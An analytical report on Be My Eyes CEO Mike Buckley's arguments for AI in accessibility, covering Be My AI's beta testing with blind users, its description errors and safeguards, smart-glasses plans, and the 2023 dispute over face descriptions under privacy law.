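# Be My Eyes CEO Mike Buckley's public case for AI in accessibility

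## Who Mike Buckley is and what he argues

Mike Buckley is the CEO of Be My Eyes, a free smartphone app that connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers over live video. Since 2023 the app has also offered Be My AI, which uses an AI model to describe photos users take. In speeches, interviews and company statements, Buckley has argued that AI can make blind people more independent, that they have to help test and shape it, and that privacy rules should not deny them what sighted people can see.

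### The company and its chief executive

Hans Jørgen Wiberg, a Danish furniture craftsman who was losing his sight, launched Be My Eyes in January 2015 because he was tired of ringing family and friends for help. A user presses one button to reach a volunteer who speaks the same language. The volunteer sees video from the user's phone and the two can talk, so the user can point the phone at a shelf and ask which can is the tomato soup. In *Mike Buckley*, a spring 2024 interview on the Accessibility and Gen AI Podcast, Buckley said that calls averaged about three minutes and totaled more than a million a year, and that the app had 630,000 users and 7.3 million volunteers.

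He also says that more than 90% of calls succeed. He explained the figure in November 2024 on *The Be My Eyes Ray-Ban Meta Smart Glasses partnership*, a podcast episode from the National Federation of the Blind (NFB), a US membership organization of blind people. He said that it comes from callers' own ratings and that bad connections cause roughly three-quarters of the failures. The figure therefore measures whether callers felt helped, which is close to but not the same as whether the volunteer was right.

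Be My Eyes is free for users, shows no advertising, and gets its money from companies. The app has a directory of customer-service lines, about 600 in mid-2024, that any user can call with a single press. Firms that sign a yearly contract also get video, so their agents can see problems such as an error message or a badly wired cable box. Microsoft, Google, Sony and Spotify have all been customers.

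Buckley's background is in corporate communications. His former colleague Mark Palmer writes in *Be My Eyes*, a friendly profile for the magazine of the advisory firm Brunswick, that Buckley was a managing partner in Brunswick's San Francisco office, then a vice president at Facebook, then a spokesman in California for Mike Bloomberg's 2020 presidential campaign. *Mike Buckley*, a short biography from Be My Eyes, also lists Twilio, a communications software company. He joined the Be My Eyes board as an investor in October 2018.

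Buckley appears to have become chief executive in December 2022. The NFB's magazine dates his appointment to December 2020 in its introduction to the speech he gave to the NFB's convention on July 6, 2023, but that looks like a mistake. In the speech itself, *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind*, Buckley (2024) refers to his "last seven months" in the job. A year after the speech, he told the podcast host Ricky Enger, in *Be My Eyes*, that he took over in December 2022.

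A month into the job, Buckley cold-called OpenAI. The company was about to release GPT-4, a language model that could take images as well as text, and it asked whether he could keep a secret and whether he wanted to be its first partner for image description. By his account, they agreed in February 2023 and had a working prototype four weeks later. OpenAI's *Be My Eyes* describes Be My Eyes employees testing the tool in early February, so his dates may be slightly off. On March 14, Be My Eyes announced the tool as "Virtual Volunteer" in *Introducing Be My AI (formerly Virtual Volunteer) for People who are Blind* (2023). It became Be My AI in July, after blind testers objected to the first name.

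### Why blind users might want a machine

The NFB speech is the fullest early version of Buckley's case. He based it on safety, efficacy and choice, and began by describing a weakness in the service his audience already liked.

Some users told the company that they sometimes didn't call because they did not want to talk to a stranger; one woman mentioned her messy kitchen. Others did not want to trouble a volunteer whom somebody else might need more. Buckley thinks the second worry is misplaced, and he is right on the numbers, since the app has more than ten volunteers for every user and most of them wait a long time for a call. But the worry can still stop people from calling.

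The worry about strangers has stronger grounds than Buckley gave in 2023. In Be My Eyes' *Respect, Trust, and Scale* (2026), he acknowledged that some volunteers had posted videos of their calls on social media, and he called the practice dehumanizing. He said this happened in fewer than 0.002% of calls, or 30 in 1.5 million. Most of these volunteers filmed with a second device, outside the app, so the company can count only the posts that somebody finds. An AI describer removes the human onlooker, but the picture then goes to a technology company, which raises separate questions about data.

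Buckley's two reasons leave out deafblind people, for whom a spoken call may be of little use. Be My AI answers in text, so they can read the reply on a refreshable braille display, as Be My Eyes (2023) pointed out when it brought the tool to Microsoft's support line.

Buckley also argues that AI adds to human help rather than replacing it. He promised the convention that the volunteer network would stay and that anyone using the AI could always call a person, to check an answer or to get one when the AI failed. Two years later he offered some evidence, saying that use of the AI had "gone through the roof" and that calls to volunteers had also gone up. His remarks appear in Be My Eyes' *How AI and Humans Are Transforming Accessibility* (2025).

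This is weaker support than it sounds, because Buckley gives total calls, and the number of users roughly doubled between mid-2023 and early 2026. Total calls could rise while each person called less often. By mid-2024 users were running 1.6 million AI sessions a month, compared with something over a million volunteer calls a year. A session may be a single photograph, so the comparison is rough, but it seems safe to say that most requests now go to AI. Buckley had anticipated this, wondering aloud to Palmer what to do with an "army of kindness" if AI came to solve 80% of the cases. He hoped to find the volunteers other work. His claim is much more convincing as a promise that a human will be there to call than as a forecast of how often people will call one.

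The promise matters because Buckley emphasizes choice. He argues that users should decide how, when and whether to use AI, and he wants them to have several alternatives to it. At the convention he announced Be My Eyes Groups, a closed circle of 15 to 20 relatives and friends who can take a call first, for example when more is at stake or the kitchen is a mess. He later said that sometimes people are better than AI and sometimes AI is better than people. It is difficult to know which is true in a given situation, because a blind user often has no independent way to tell that a description is wrong. Buckley warned the audience that the AI could be confident and mistaken.

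Buckley said he was very wary of AI hype, of technology companies that overpromise, and of companies that build things for blind people rather than with them, so he read out testers' comments instead of praising the tool himself. That is a decent practice, but he chose the comments, all four were glowing, and he went on to say that he had never been more excited about a piece of technology. He had been less guarded that spring, when he told OpenAI that the tool was a "fantastic development for humanity" and also "an enormous commercial opportunity". Still, his pitch listed the product's faults, including invented details and blurred faces, which few sales pitches do. Around the same time, he told Palmer that the risk from AI was real and needed regulation.

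### Who pays

Buckley has said repeatedly that Be My Eyes will never charge blind people. His main reason is that 65% to 70% of them are unemployed or underemployed, depending on the source. Some colleagues, including the founder, Wiberg, have pushed back and suggested that the company might charge for certain things, but Buckley refused.

Buckley also has a commercial reason to keep the service free. He told the Accessibility and Gen AI Podcast that good AI would soon be cheap or free and built into every product, leaving the company's community of users and volunteers as its only lasting advantage. A free service keeps that community large. He said he learned this lesson at Facebook, where he thought the $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp was insane and later decided it was brilliant. The pledge is probably more dependable because it also serves the company's interest, at least while it continues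 to do so.

If users don't pay, companies must. Be My Eyes used to present accessibility to them as a human right and the right thing to do, but Buckley says that argument played "not too well" in many companies. He doesn't think this makes them bad, since they have shareholders and many other things to do. In his experience, putting the moral case next to a measurable saving works. His host Eamon McErlean, who leads accessibility work at the software company ServiceNow, agreed but added legal compliance as a motive, and Buckley granted that new rules in Europe were starting to push companies to act. That concession complicates his argument somewhat, because a company that fears a penalty is responding to a cost that exists only because legislators accepted an argument about rights.

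His evidence for the saving comes from Microsoft's support line for disabled customers. He said a blind caller's problem takes 20 minutes to solve by audio alone and 10 to 11 minutes when the agent can see it through Be My Eyes. The AI takes four minutes when it works, which was about 40% of the time.

The table applies these figures to 100 calls, counting each video call as 10.5 minutes. It assumes that every caller in the AI rows tries the AI first, that those it can't help then video-call an agent, and that these video calls are no longer than average. Buckley did not say how long a failed AI attempt lasts, so the last two columns show callers' total time if a failed attempt adds nothing and if it adds four minutes, the same as a successful one.

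| 100 calls | Agents' minutes | Callers' minutes, failed attempts free | Callers' minutes, failed attempts take 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Video | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| AI first, solves 40% | 630 | 790 | 1,030 |
| AI first, solves 90% | 105 | 465 | 505 |

The AI is clearly worth having for Microsoft, since it cuts agents' time by 40% on top of what video already saved. The saving is probably a bit smaller in practice, because the AI is likely to solve the easy problems and leave agents the slow ones, and the figure doesn't include what Microsoft pays for the service. Callers save only 20 minutes across 100 calls at a 40% success rate, once failed attempts are counted. If video calls take 10 minutes, the lower end of Buckley's range, callers save nothing. Trying the AI first saves them time overall only if the success rate times the length of a human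 call is more than the length of the attempt, and in this case both are 4 minutes. Nearly all of the callers' gain comes from letting a human agent see the problem.

The 90% row uses a rate the company had claimed earlier. In November 2023 Be My Eyes announced that its AI was resolving 90% of the Microsoft cases in which customers tried it, in four minutes on average against 12 with a live agent. If that were the true rate, callers would save half their time. But the company based the rate on only 10% of these customers choosing to go on to a human agent, so people who gave up in frustration or called back the next day would count as successes. Buckley did not explain why the figure he gave a few months later was only 40%. The two figures may cover different sets of callers, as the tool was by then reaching other brands. The 40% figure seems safer to plan with.

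### Glasses, a million users and a foundation

Buckley closed the NFB speech with the hope of an affordable wearable assistant that a blind person can use whenever and however they like. A wearable would leave the user's hands free, which would help someone crossing an airport with a suitcase in one hand and a cane or a guide dog's harness in the other. In 2024 he said such a device has to work, has to be cheap, and should not come with a monthly fee. He thought it would never spread far at $1,500 or $2,000, but that a $300 device with no subscription would do "pretty well".

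Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have a camera and a voice assistant, passed the price test that same year. From November 2024, wearers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia could call a Be My Eyes volunteer by voice. It was less clear whether the glasses worked well enough. Buckley told the National Federation of the Blind that most people got around two hours from the battery, and that a few had bought a second pair to swap in. Be My AI was not on the glasses, and users complained that Meta's own AI answered so tersely that they had to keep asking. The program's host, Jonathan Mosen, added that when his wife questioned her glasses in a supermarket, strangers came over to help, which is roughly what many people use AI to avoid. Buckley replied that this was the worst the technology would ever be. He has a point about battery life, since Meta now lists up to eight hours for the second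 generation and four for the first, though for general use rather than continuous video.

By the summer of 2025, Buckley was describing the glasses as power for a large section of humanity. In Be My Eyes' *Why Smart Glasses Are the Next Frontier in Assistive Tech* (2025), he gave the example of a blind father who had used them with Be My Eyes to read a book to his two-year-old daughter for the first time. The trusted circles he had announced at the NFB convention reached Meta's glasses in April 2026, according to the Be My Eyes newsletter (2026).

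AI that describes live video has been slower to arrive. In spring 2024 Buckley thought it was coming faster than people realized, and soon after he told Enger that testing had begun with OpenAI on a version that would talk with the user in real time. The following March, in Double Tap's *Be My Eyes CEO Talks Mac OS App & 'That' Video* (2025), he explained why users still did not have it. A year later it was still on a list of things to develop.

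The list belonged to the Be My Eyes Foundation, a nonprofit that started on March 12, 2026. The same day, Be My Eyes (2026) announced that it had passed one million blind and low-vision users and ten million volunteers. Buckley chairs the foundation's board, and Bryan Bashin, a former head of the San Francisco LightHouse for the Blind, is president. According to Be My Eyes (2026), the foundation aims to keep accessibility technology free for blind people everywhere, including tools that may never make a profit, and hopes to build an endowment that can pay for this for decades.

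In 2024 Buckley expected AI to be cheap or free everywhere. Later, in Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation*, an interview with a technology program for blind people, he warned of a "digital divide" in which those with less money get worse AI. Both views can be true if ordinary AI becomes cheap while the best stays expensive, and live video needs a lot of computing. But the change does mean that the pledge to keep the service free now depends on fundraising as well as on corporate customers. The foundation's first backers are Microsoft, a major customer of Be My Eyes, and OpenAI, which supplies its AI. A large endowment would reduce that dependence.

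The foundation also hopes to reach perhaps 50 million blind users by 2035, out of an estimated 340 million blind and low-vision people worldwide. Buckley told Double Tap that about 16,000 new users were joining each month. At that pace, the app would have just under three million users by the end of 2035. It would have to grow about 26 times as fast to reach 50 million.

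## Testing with blind users, and the errors that remain

Buckley describes "with not for" as a fundamental design principle at Be My Eyes, meaning that blind people should help build a product rather than receive it finished. His main example is the 2023 test of Be My AI. He told the NFB convention that the test was "functionally being directed by blind and low-vision people around the world".

### How the test worked

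Be My Eyes began testing the AI in March 2023 with a small group of beta testers, which grew to nearly 200 by early July. They took photos, asked the AI follow-up questions, and tried it on subway maps, comics, electronic schematics and restaurant menus. At first they reported problems in a WhatsApp group, but after more than 1,000 messages the company moved the discussion to Slack, where it could run separate channels. Testers posted dozens of messages a day about bugs, accuracy and interface design. Their feedback also led to the July name change.

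By then the group had run more than 7,000 AI sessions, according to Buckley, or about 35 per tester over nearly four months. The testers included Bryan Bashin, then the company's vice chairman, the NFB's president, Mark Riccobono, and the podcast host Jonathan Mosen. People like these are good at finding faults, but they are not typical blind users and probably know a lot more about technology than the average user.

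OpenAI's figures agree with Buckley's. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), OpenAI's safety report on the version of GPT-4 that reads images, gives nearly 200 testers from March to early August and 16,000 by September. By then, they were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day. Buckley's later figure of 19,000 testers before wide release fits that growth. OpenAI presumably got its tester counts from Be My Eyes, so this isn't really independent confirmation.

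Buckley thinks the beta test, with 19,000 people, must be the largest ever run with blind and low-vision users. But nearly all of them joined after early August, when the product already had its name and basic form. They could show how it performed on a huge range of ordinary photos, while the first 200 testers had much more opportunity to argue about what it should be.

### Influence on OpenAI's model

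Buckley also claimed on the Accessibility and Gen AI Podcast that blind people "fundamentally shaped the model that OpenAI now gives everybody in the world", because they were the first to use it and report where it went wrong.

OpenAI confirms that the testers found errors in the model, as well as limitations caused by the product's design and by policy. Testers also asked repeatedly for descriptions of faces, and OpenAI responded that it was designing safeguards so that Be My Eyes could describe people without naming them. This response is the clearest sign of the testers' influence, although it concerned only Be My Eyes and not the model everybody else used. Buckley says the testers also changed the company's whole approach to the interface, but the only specific change he has described is the new name.

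There is less evidence that the blind testers changed the model itself. OpenAI finished training it in 2022, before any of them had access. The company kept adjusting the model afterwards, so they could still have had an effect, and Buckley says that OpenAI used their feedback in its data and its prompting (the instructions a model receives along with a request). But when OpenAI explains where it got examples for this later training, it mentions outside experts who had tried to make the model misbehave, and no blind testers. It also refined its models using what it learned from the requests of more than a thousand other early users.

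OpenAI reports that hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, became noticeably rarer and less severe during the test. Testers also noticed that the AI got better at reading text and gave deeper descriptions. OpenAI gives no figures for these changes, and some of the improvement might have come from testers learning to take better photos. To show the testers' influence, OpenAI could run the March and September versions on the same set of blind users' photos, count the errors, and publish a list of the changes that testers' reports prompted. OpenAI did publish before-and-after figures on how often its refusals of illicit requests were suitably short, which rose from 44.4% to 72.2%.

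Blind people seem to have shaped Be My AI. They probably helped improve OpenAI's model as well, but the evidence doesn't show that they "fundamentally shaped" it.

### Advice to other companies

Buckley asks much less of other software companies. He says a few disabled testers will improve a product even if they join only a month or two before launch, and that companies don't need a thousand. The fixes testers ask for are usually small changes to the code or the interface. This is useful advice for companies that would otherwise do nothing. There seem to be many of them, since designers of AI often leave blind and visually impaired users out of the process, according to Georgia Tech (2026).

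His host Eamon McErlean replied that the earlier the testing, the better. A month before launch, a company can still relabel a button, but it probably can't rethink how people use the product, even if testers ask it to. That may be one reason the fixes look so small to Buckley.

Be My Eyes did far more than Buckley recommends, testing for about half a year and including blind people among its leaders, but some basic choices in Be My AI still hinder users. The best evidence is *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Maryland and the University of Texas at Austin. They recruited 11 blind people and used five lab tasks, such as finding an exit door, to teach them ways to steer the AI's answers. The participants then used Be My AI in daily life for 10 days, kept a diary, and discussed it in a final interview. The researchers collected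 418 interactions, 55 from the lab and 363 from the diaries.

In the diaries, users typically entered 10 words per interaction and got 160 back. Be My AI began by describing the whole photo and did not let users send a question with their first picture. Six of the 11 users considered this a critical limitation because they often had to sit through a long description before they could ask their question. One of them, who had been looking for her keys, said she has a question in mind before she takes a picture. Mirchandani (2026) highlighted the same problem in *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles*, which reports on a Maryland study of Be My AI, apparently the same one.

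The AI also gave positions within the photo, such as "top left of the image", but participants wanted positions relative to their own hand or to something they could find by touch. One woman got a more useful answer after she wrote that she was blind and couldn't see what was in the frame, which users of an app for blind people should not have to explain.

In 2023, testers had welcomed deeper descriptions. A long description may well thrill someone who has never had one but become tiresome with repetition. Some testers may have asked for a way to put the question first, and the company may have had a reason to say no. A test with 19,000 people did not settle the matter before launch. The researchers used versions 6.0 to 6.3 of the app, so Be My Eyes may have changed this since.

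### Errors and safeguards

At the NFB convention, Buckley admitted that the AI had invented details, including a red tip on Bashin's cane. According to OpenAI, one tester got a confident description of an item that was not on the menu.

The person demonstrating the AI can also miss its errors. On the podcast, Buckley photographed his screen and said the picture showed himself and his two hosts. The AI described two men, but Buckley called this "the description of the three of us" and "quite accurate". Perhaps one of them was out of the frame, but a blind user relying on the description would not have known that anyone was missing.

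Be My Eyes offers two main safeguards. Users can switch directly from an AI session to a volunteer, and the company warns them not to rely on Be My AI for health and safety tasks, such as reading a prescription, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing a street. It also warns them never to use AI in place of a white cane or a guide dog.

Asking a volunteer works well when the user already doubts an answer, but it doesn't help with errors that sound plausible. Warnings can help with those errors because they tell people in advance which answers to check. But the warnings are easy to forget when reading labels, which is one of the most obvious uses for such a tool.

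Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analyzed a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind that covered AI description tools in general. Of 290 blind and low-vision users, 93% used such tools to read text and 21% said that an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of users without disabilities. One person asked about the directions on a tube of topical medication and got instructions to chew four tablets twice a day. That person caught the mistake because it was absurd, but a wrong yet believable number of daily applications would have been more dangerous.

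The 21% figure is the share of users who reported a harmful mistake, not an error rate. About half of these blind and low-vision users use AI descriptions every day, so someone who reported one harmful mistake may have received hundreds of descriptions. Still, 21% is a lot of people, and the true share could be higher because people can only report the mistakes they discovered.

The Maryland study comes closer to providing a success rate. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues report results separately for short and long exchanges. Across both, users said they got what they needed in roughly 84% of diary interactions. Most of these took place at home or in other familiar places, when the user was not in a hurry. The rate might well be lower for someone rushing to catch a train at an unfamiliar station.

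Many failures began with the photo. Text on bottles was especially hard to capture, and the AI gave generic advice, such as to hold the camera steady, when users needed to know which way to move it. Taking more pictures solved 66% of the cases in which the first photo lacked the information. In other cases the AI gave wrong answers. It gave February 2024 as the expiration date on a bag of salad that the user knew couldn't be that old. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check.

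So a user's report of success does not prove that the answer was right. In another two-week diary study, described by A11y Paradise, 20 blind and low-vision people used an app that worked much like Be My AI and ran on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The AI gave wrong answers to 22.2% of requests and no answer to another 10.8%, yet participants rated their satisfaction 4.13 out of 5 on average. The app was not Be My AI, and newer models may do better, but one wrong answer in five is far too many for anything important.

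Some descriptions are hard to classify as right or wrong. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), based on interviews with 14 Be My AI users and an analysis of the app's descriptions, identifies hallucinations as a problem, but also misreadings of social situations and of who people are, and failures to grasp what the user was trying to do.

Participants in the Maryland study devised their own checks. They felt for objects, compared answers from several AI apps, and tended to ask a sighted person about medication. Some asked the same question again, which is a much less reliable check. When the AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, one man asked whether the label read $69.99, and the AI then gave the correct price. The researchers could not tell whether it had re-read the label or just repeated his figure. It would be safer to take a new photo and ask for the price without suggesting one.

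### AI as a mirror

Questions about how somebody looks often have no correct answer to check. Milagros Costabel, a journalist who has been blind all her life, described asking such questions in a BBC article that The Financial Express (2026) reprinted. Each morning she spends 20 minutes applying five skincare products, then photographs herself and has the AI in Be My Eyes describe the photos. She asks whether her skin looks the way she wants it to and whether she should change anything about her appearance.

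This is a good example of what Buckley means by independence. Sighted people check their faces without asking anyone, and Costabel can now do so without involving a stranger. A participant in the Maryland study similarly used a photo of herself in a striped dress to go through her outfit item by item, down to her earrings.

But Costabel also writes that the emotional and psychological effects are only starting to emerge. Unlike a mirror, an AI may judge a face as well as show what it looks like. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors*, a summary of her article, raises the concern that models learn conventional standards of beauty from their training data. TechRepublic's *How AI Mirrors Are Changing the Way Blind People See Themselves* raises the same concern, but part of its evidence is about AI that generates pictures, which may not behave like AI that describes them. Nobody seems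 to have measured how Be My AI judges faces, or how hearing such judgments every morning affects people.

Users differ on how much judgment they want from the AI. One woman in the Maryland study would have liked it to suggest, without being asked, that a red shirt would look better. A man in the same study wanted everything described as neutrally as possible, after the AI had left out details it treated as inappropriate. A sensible default would be to describe first and give an opinion only when asked.

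### The live video that has not arrived

In a 2024 OpenAI video that went viral, a blind man used Be My Eyes with an AI that described his surroundings as he moved and discussed them with him. That spring, Buckley had said that live description depended on better models, enough computing chips and battery power. Be My Eyes still lacked the feature when Double Tap interviewed him in March 2025.

In *When is be my eyes going to get the live feature*, a post on a forum for blind users of Apple products, Doll Eye (2025) wondered whether cost was delaying the feature. Another user guessed that the company did not yet trust its accuracy, and preferred to wait for a polished version. Both explanations are plausible.

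The feature does not appear to have reached users yet. Be My Eyes (2026) announced new hands-free functions for Meta's glasses in March, but these connect the wearer to friends, family and company service centers, so a person still does the describing.

Other companies have gone ahead with live video tools. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) studied eight blind and visually impaired people using live video in ChatGPT. Google now has Guided Vision, which describes what an Android phone's camera sees for blind and low-vision users, according to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026).

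Live video could fix the most common problem in the Maryland study, because the AI could help users aim the camera before they missed the shot. It would also make errors more dangerous. People would be tempted to use it while walking, even though Be My Eyes warns them not to rely on AI then, and they would have less time to doubt an answer or call a volunteer. One participant said she would not use even the photo version on the street, because it would distract her from her surroundings.

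## Faces, privacy law and equal access to information

For several days in September 2023, Be My AI would not process most photos with a face in them, which would have disrupted Costabel's morning routine. OpenAI was worried about privacy, while blind users wanted to know what sighted people can see. Be My Eyes mostly sided with its users over OpenAI, its supplier.

### How face descriptions disappeared and returned

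The first testers received descriptions of faces in photos, but by the summer OpenAI was obscuring faces. During his July 6 speech to the NFB, Buckley photographed the organization's president, Mark Riccobono. The AI described a man in a suit and tie near a podium but did not describe his face. Buckley asked how the tool could then help people with social media or holiday cards. He said "we probably have to lobby some regulators" so that it would work for blind people as it does for sighted people.

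Later that month The New York Times covered the change in an article that Deccan Herald reprinted. The app had told Jonathan Mosen that it was hiding faces for privacy reasons. Mosen was disappointed because he felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

The app was describing faces again by September 8, according to users' posts on AppleVis (2023), a website for blind users of Apple products. A week later it was rejecting whole photographs because it had detected a person. In the comments on AppleVis' *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), one woman complained that she couldn't get a description of a funnel cake, apparently because she was holding it. A man who had just married got no descriptions of the wedding photos, although the app had described a family gathering in detail the day before. The app still described a few pictures of people for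 some users, and nobody could work out why.

On September 18, 2023, Be My Eyes published a statement titled *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*. The company accepted that OpenAI had "legitimate privacy considerations" but called the result frustrating and disappointing. It distinguished facial description (what a face looks like), which it wanted, from facial identification (whose face it is), which it said raised complicated legal issues that would take longer to resolve. The company promised to work with regulators and blindness organizations, but warned that it might not be able to fully enable descriptions in the short term.

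They came back the next morning. David Redmond, who covered the dispute for Vision Ireland, an Irish charity for blind people, noticed that Be My Eyes had issued a "seemingly unrelated" privacy policy update shortly before. When he asked Buckley about it, Buckley only confirmed that the feature was working and referred him to the statement. New terms of service had also come out on September 4, four days before users reported the earlier return. The timing suggests that the obstacle was legal rather than technical, but it doesn't prove that either document removed it.

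Andy Lane, a tester, gave another explanation on September 18, when he posted that the companies hoped to switch off face descriptions only where the law forbade them. Illinois would then have been an obvious candidate. But in the discussion under *Exciting news! Be My Eyes is going live with Be My AI* (Lane, 2023), he told a user whose photos kept failing that this shouldn't happen even in Illinois.

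The restored descriptions had limits. The safeguards planned for Be My Eyes ruled out naming people, and OpenAI had trained the model more generally to refuse questions about a person's identity, age or race, or about whether two pictures showed the same person. In practice, Be My AI was slightly less strict. After the descriptions returned, it described Redmond as a young man, and when he jokingly asked whether he was a fine specimen, it agreed that he had "a pleasant demeanor".

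Users disagreed about how complete the AI's descriptions of faces had ever been. One said it could never fully describe a face, down to the eyebrows, nose and chin, while another said it had answered questions about such details for him. A separate filter for "sensitive" images was still annoying users in October. Before the September block, a woman in a bikini had sat listening and laughing as the AI refused to say more about her to protect her privacy.

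### The argument for equal access

Buckley's argument begins with the fact that sighted people can see what others look like without asking. OpenAI accepted this, calling it information they can obtain "simply by standing in any public space or looking in a mirror".

Blind people also have uses for this information. Be My Eyes named three: checking their own appearance, enjoying family photos, and following social media. The woman with the funnel cake and her boyfriend, who is also blind, had been sending each other selfies, and she said the block felt like having their eyes pulled out. The newly married man could have asked his sighted wife to describe the wedding photos, but he said it wasn't the same. One tester thanked Be My Eyes for descriptions of relatives, including some who had died. In Be My Eyes' *A Game Changer* (2026), a blind woman who is chief privacy officer of an engineering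 company says she tried the app after a friend used it to check her lipstick.

The conclusion that a tool treats blind people unequally by withholding faces follows only if the AI does nothing to the person in the picture that a sighted onlooker wouldn't do. That assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

Redmond compared the problem to taking a guide dog in a taxi, where a blind passenger's right to travel with the dog overrides the driver's right to object to an animal in the car. He asked whether a right to accurate descriptions might similarly override the public's objections to having AI analyze their faces, and said that neither society nor the law had decided. The comparison shows that other people must sometimes put up with things so that blind people can take part in ordinary life. But unlike the driver, people whose faces are analyzed may not know about it or have a chance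 to object, and their pictures are sent to a server.

OpenAI's restrictions applied only to the AI, so a blind person could still call a volunteer and ask what somebody looked like. The restrictions therefore pushed users back toward the strangers some of them had wanted to avoid. This may not have been better for the person in the picture either, since a volunteer might recognize or remember them.

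### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI was building a model for the general public, most of whom can see, and some of whom would want to identify strangers. Its policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal told the Times that the model could recognize mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. The only person at OpenAI it recognized was Sam Altman. Its ability was much more limited than that of specialized face-search tools, but a later model might recognize far more faces. OpenAI also tested whether the model could match a person across several photos, which might help someone follow a stranger without knowing their name.

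The model might also get the name wrong. Agarwal said it might invent a name for someone on the threshold of being famous, or give one technology executive the name of another. Such mistakes are particularly bad for blind users, who may not notice them until they have greeted the wrong person.

OpenAI also worried about what the model would say about gender and emotion. When its testers asked an early version to advise a woman in a picture, the model focused on her weight. The company pointed out that even a model equally accurate for every group could cause harm, depending on how people used it. It therefore trained the model to refuse questions that can't be answered from a picture, such as which person is more dangerous. In its internal tests, the model refused all such questions and more than 98% of requests to identify people.

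Finally, laws in Illinois and European countries require companies to get people's consent before using biometric data, such as a faceprint (a set of measurements that can identify a face).

Describing people without identifying them addresses perhaps half of these concerns. An app that never names anyone can't reveal a stranger's name or invent one, but the safeguard has to work, and Redmond had once received a name without asking for it. Describing people also still involves judgments about gender and emotion. Someone going through wedding photos probably wants to know both that a guest is smiling and that she seems happy, though the second is a guess. Here too, the AI could start with the visible details and then label its guesses. Refusing to mention age at all is harder to reconcile with equal access, because sighted people form an impression of it immediately and are often wrong too.

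OpenAI publicly asked whether blind people should get special consideration on these questions, and its plans for Be My Eyes suggest that it thought they should. At the time, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used the same technology, told users that faces were blurred for privacy. An exception for blind people seems defensible as long as it only covers describing faces. A sighted person who lied to get into the app would learn little about a stranger that they couldn't already see.

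### Consent from the person in the picture

A photo submitted to Be My AI goes to Be My Eyes and its AI provider, whereas a glance leaves no copy. The people in the photo may not know that anyone has taken it.

Be My Eyes tried to deal with this in its September 2023 terms by getting consent from the user. In the summary, Be My Eyes (2023) told users that by submitting an image "of yourself or others" they consented to processing, "including in ways that might be considered biometric scanning in some jurisdictions". This works for a selfie but does very little for anyone else in the picture, because a person can't normally sign away a stranger's rights. The same terms committed users to arbitration and had them give up the right to bring a class action. A passer-by had agreed to neither, so the terms protected Be My Eyes much better against its own users than against the people they photographed.

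One reply is that, under Be My Eyes' *Privacy Policy* (2026), the AI provider does not store users' photos and may use them only to answer the query. This is an important protection because it prevents the provider from searching the photos for faces later. But Be My Eyes itself stores the photos. It deletes them if the user asks, which is little help to a bystander who doesn't know the photo exists. And where a law requires consent before a company scans a face, deleting the photo afterwards doesn't meet that requirement.

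A better reply is that the right comparison may be with the photos sighted people take, rather than with a glance. Sighted people constantly take photos with strangers in the background, and their phones often copy these to online storage. They also post pictures of friends without asking. If society tolerates this for convenience or fun, it is hard to see why a blind person should need everyone's permission to find out what is in a photo.

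The strength of the objection also depends heavily on the picture. It has no force against a selfie and little against a family photo or a published picture. It is strongest for a stranger who is just walking past in the street. The objection is weak in all three of Be My Eyes' examples, but OpenAI's testers also wanted to know what the people they met looked like.

### What the Illinois law covers

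Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the iris or retina, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must inform the person in writing and get a written release from them or their legal representative. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. The act excludes photographs, but courts have allowed lawsuits over face scans that companies made from photographs. Meta paid $650 million to settle one such case, according to Techwalla's *Meta Smart Glasses for Blind People Face Serious Privacy Tradeoffs*.

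Describing people without identifying them probably falls outside the act, though this isn't settled. The best guide is *Zellmer v. Meta*, which a federal appeals court in California decided in 2024. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but his friends had uploaded photos of him, and Facebook had turned his face into a string of numbers to check whether it matched a user. The court held that the act protects non-users as well as users, but Zellmer lost because Facebook could not use those numbers to identify him.

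The ruling mostly favors Be My AI. A model that describes brown hair and a smile has not obviously collected anything that could identify someone. But the ruling doesn't bind Illinois's own courts, and it depended on whether the data could identify someone rather than on what Facebook did with it. GPT-4 could recognize some faces, though it was trained to refuse to identify them, so a celebrity might have a better case than Zellmer did. If the act does apply, the ruling makes the consent clause in Be My Eyes' terms look even weaker, because the person in the photo would have to agree.

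Possible damages were very large in 2023 because the Illinois Supreme Court had ruled that February, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that every scan without consent was a separate violation. If a blind man photographed his wife 300 times and a court treated each description as a negligent scan, she could in theory claim $300,000, at $1,000 per scan. In August 2024 Illinois amended the act so that a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way, which would reduce her claim to $1,000. Federal judges at first disagreed about whether this limit applied to earlier violations, so it was less clear how much she could claim for photos from 2023.

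The amendment makes family photos much less risky for the companies, but it barely changes the risk from photos of strangers, because each stranger has a separate claim. It also allows electronic signatures, which make it easier to get consent from a spouse but not from a stranger on the street.

European law makes a similar distinction. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to biometric data when a company processes it to identify a particular person. Describing someone's appearance without identifying them probably avoids that stricter rule. But a photo of a recognizable person is still personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for handling it.

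### From describing people to naming them

Taken literally, equal access includes recognizing people as well as having them described, since sighted people can recognize their friends across a room. Be My Eyes set identification aside in 2023 because the law was complicated, not because it thought identification was wrong. OpenAI hoped "someday" to let blind people identify others "just like sighted people do".

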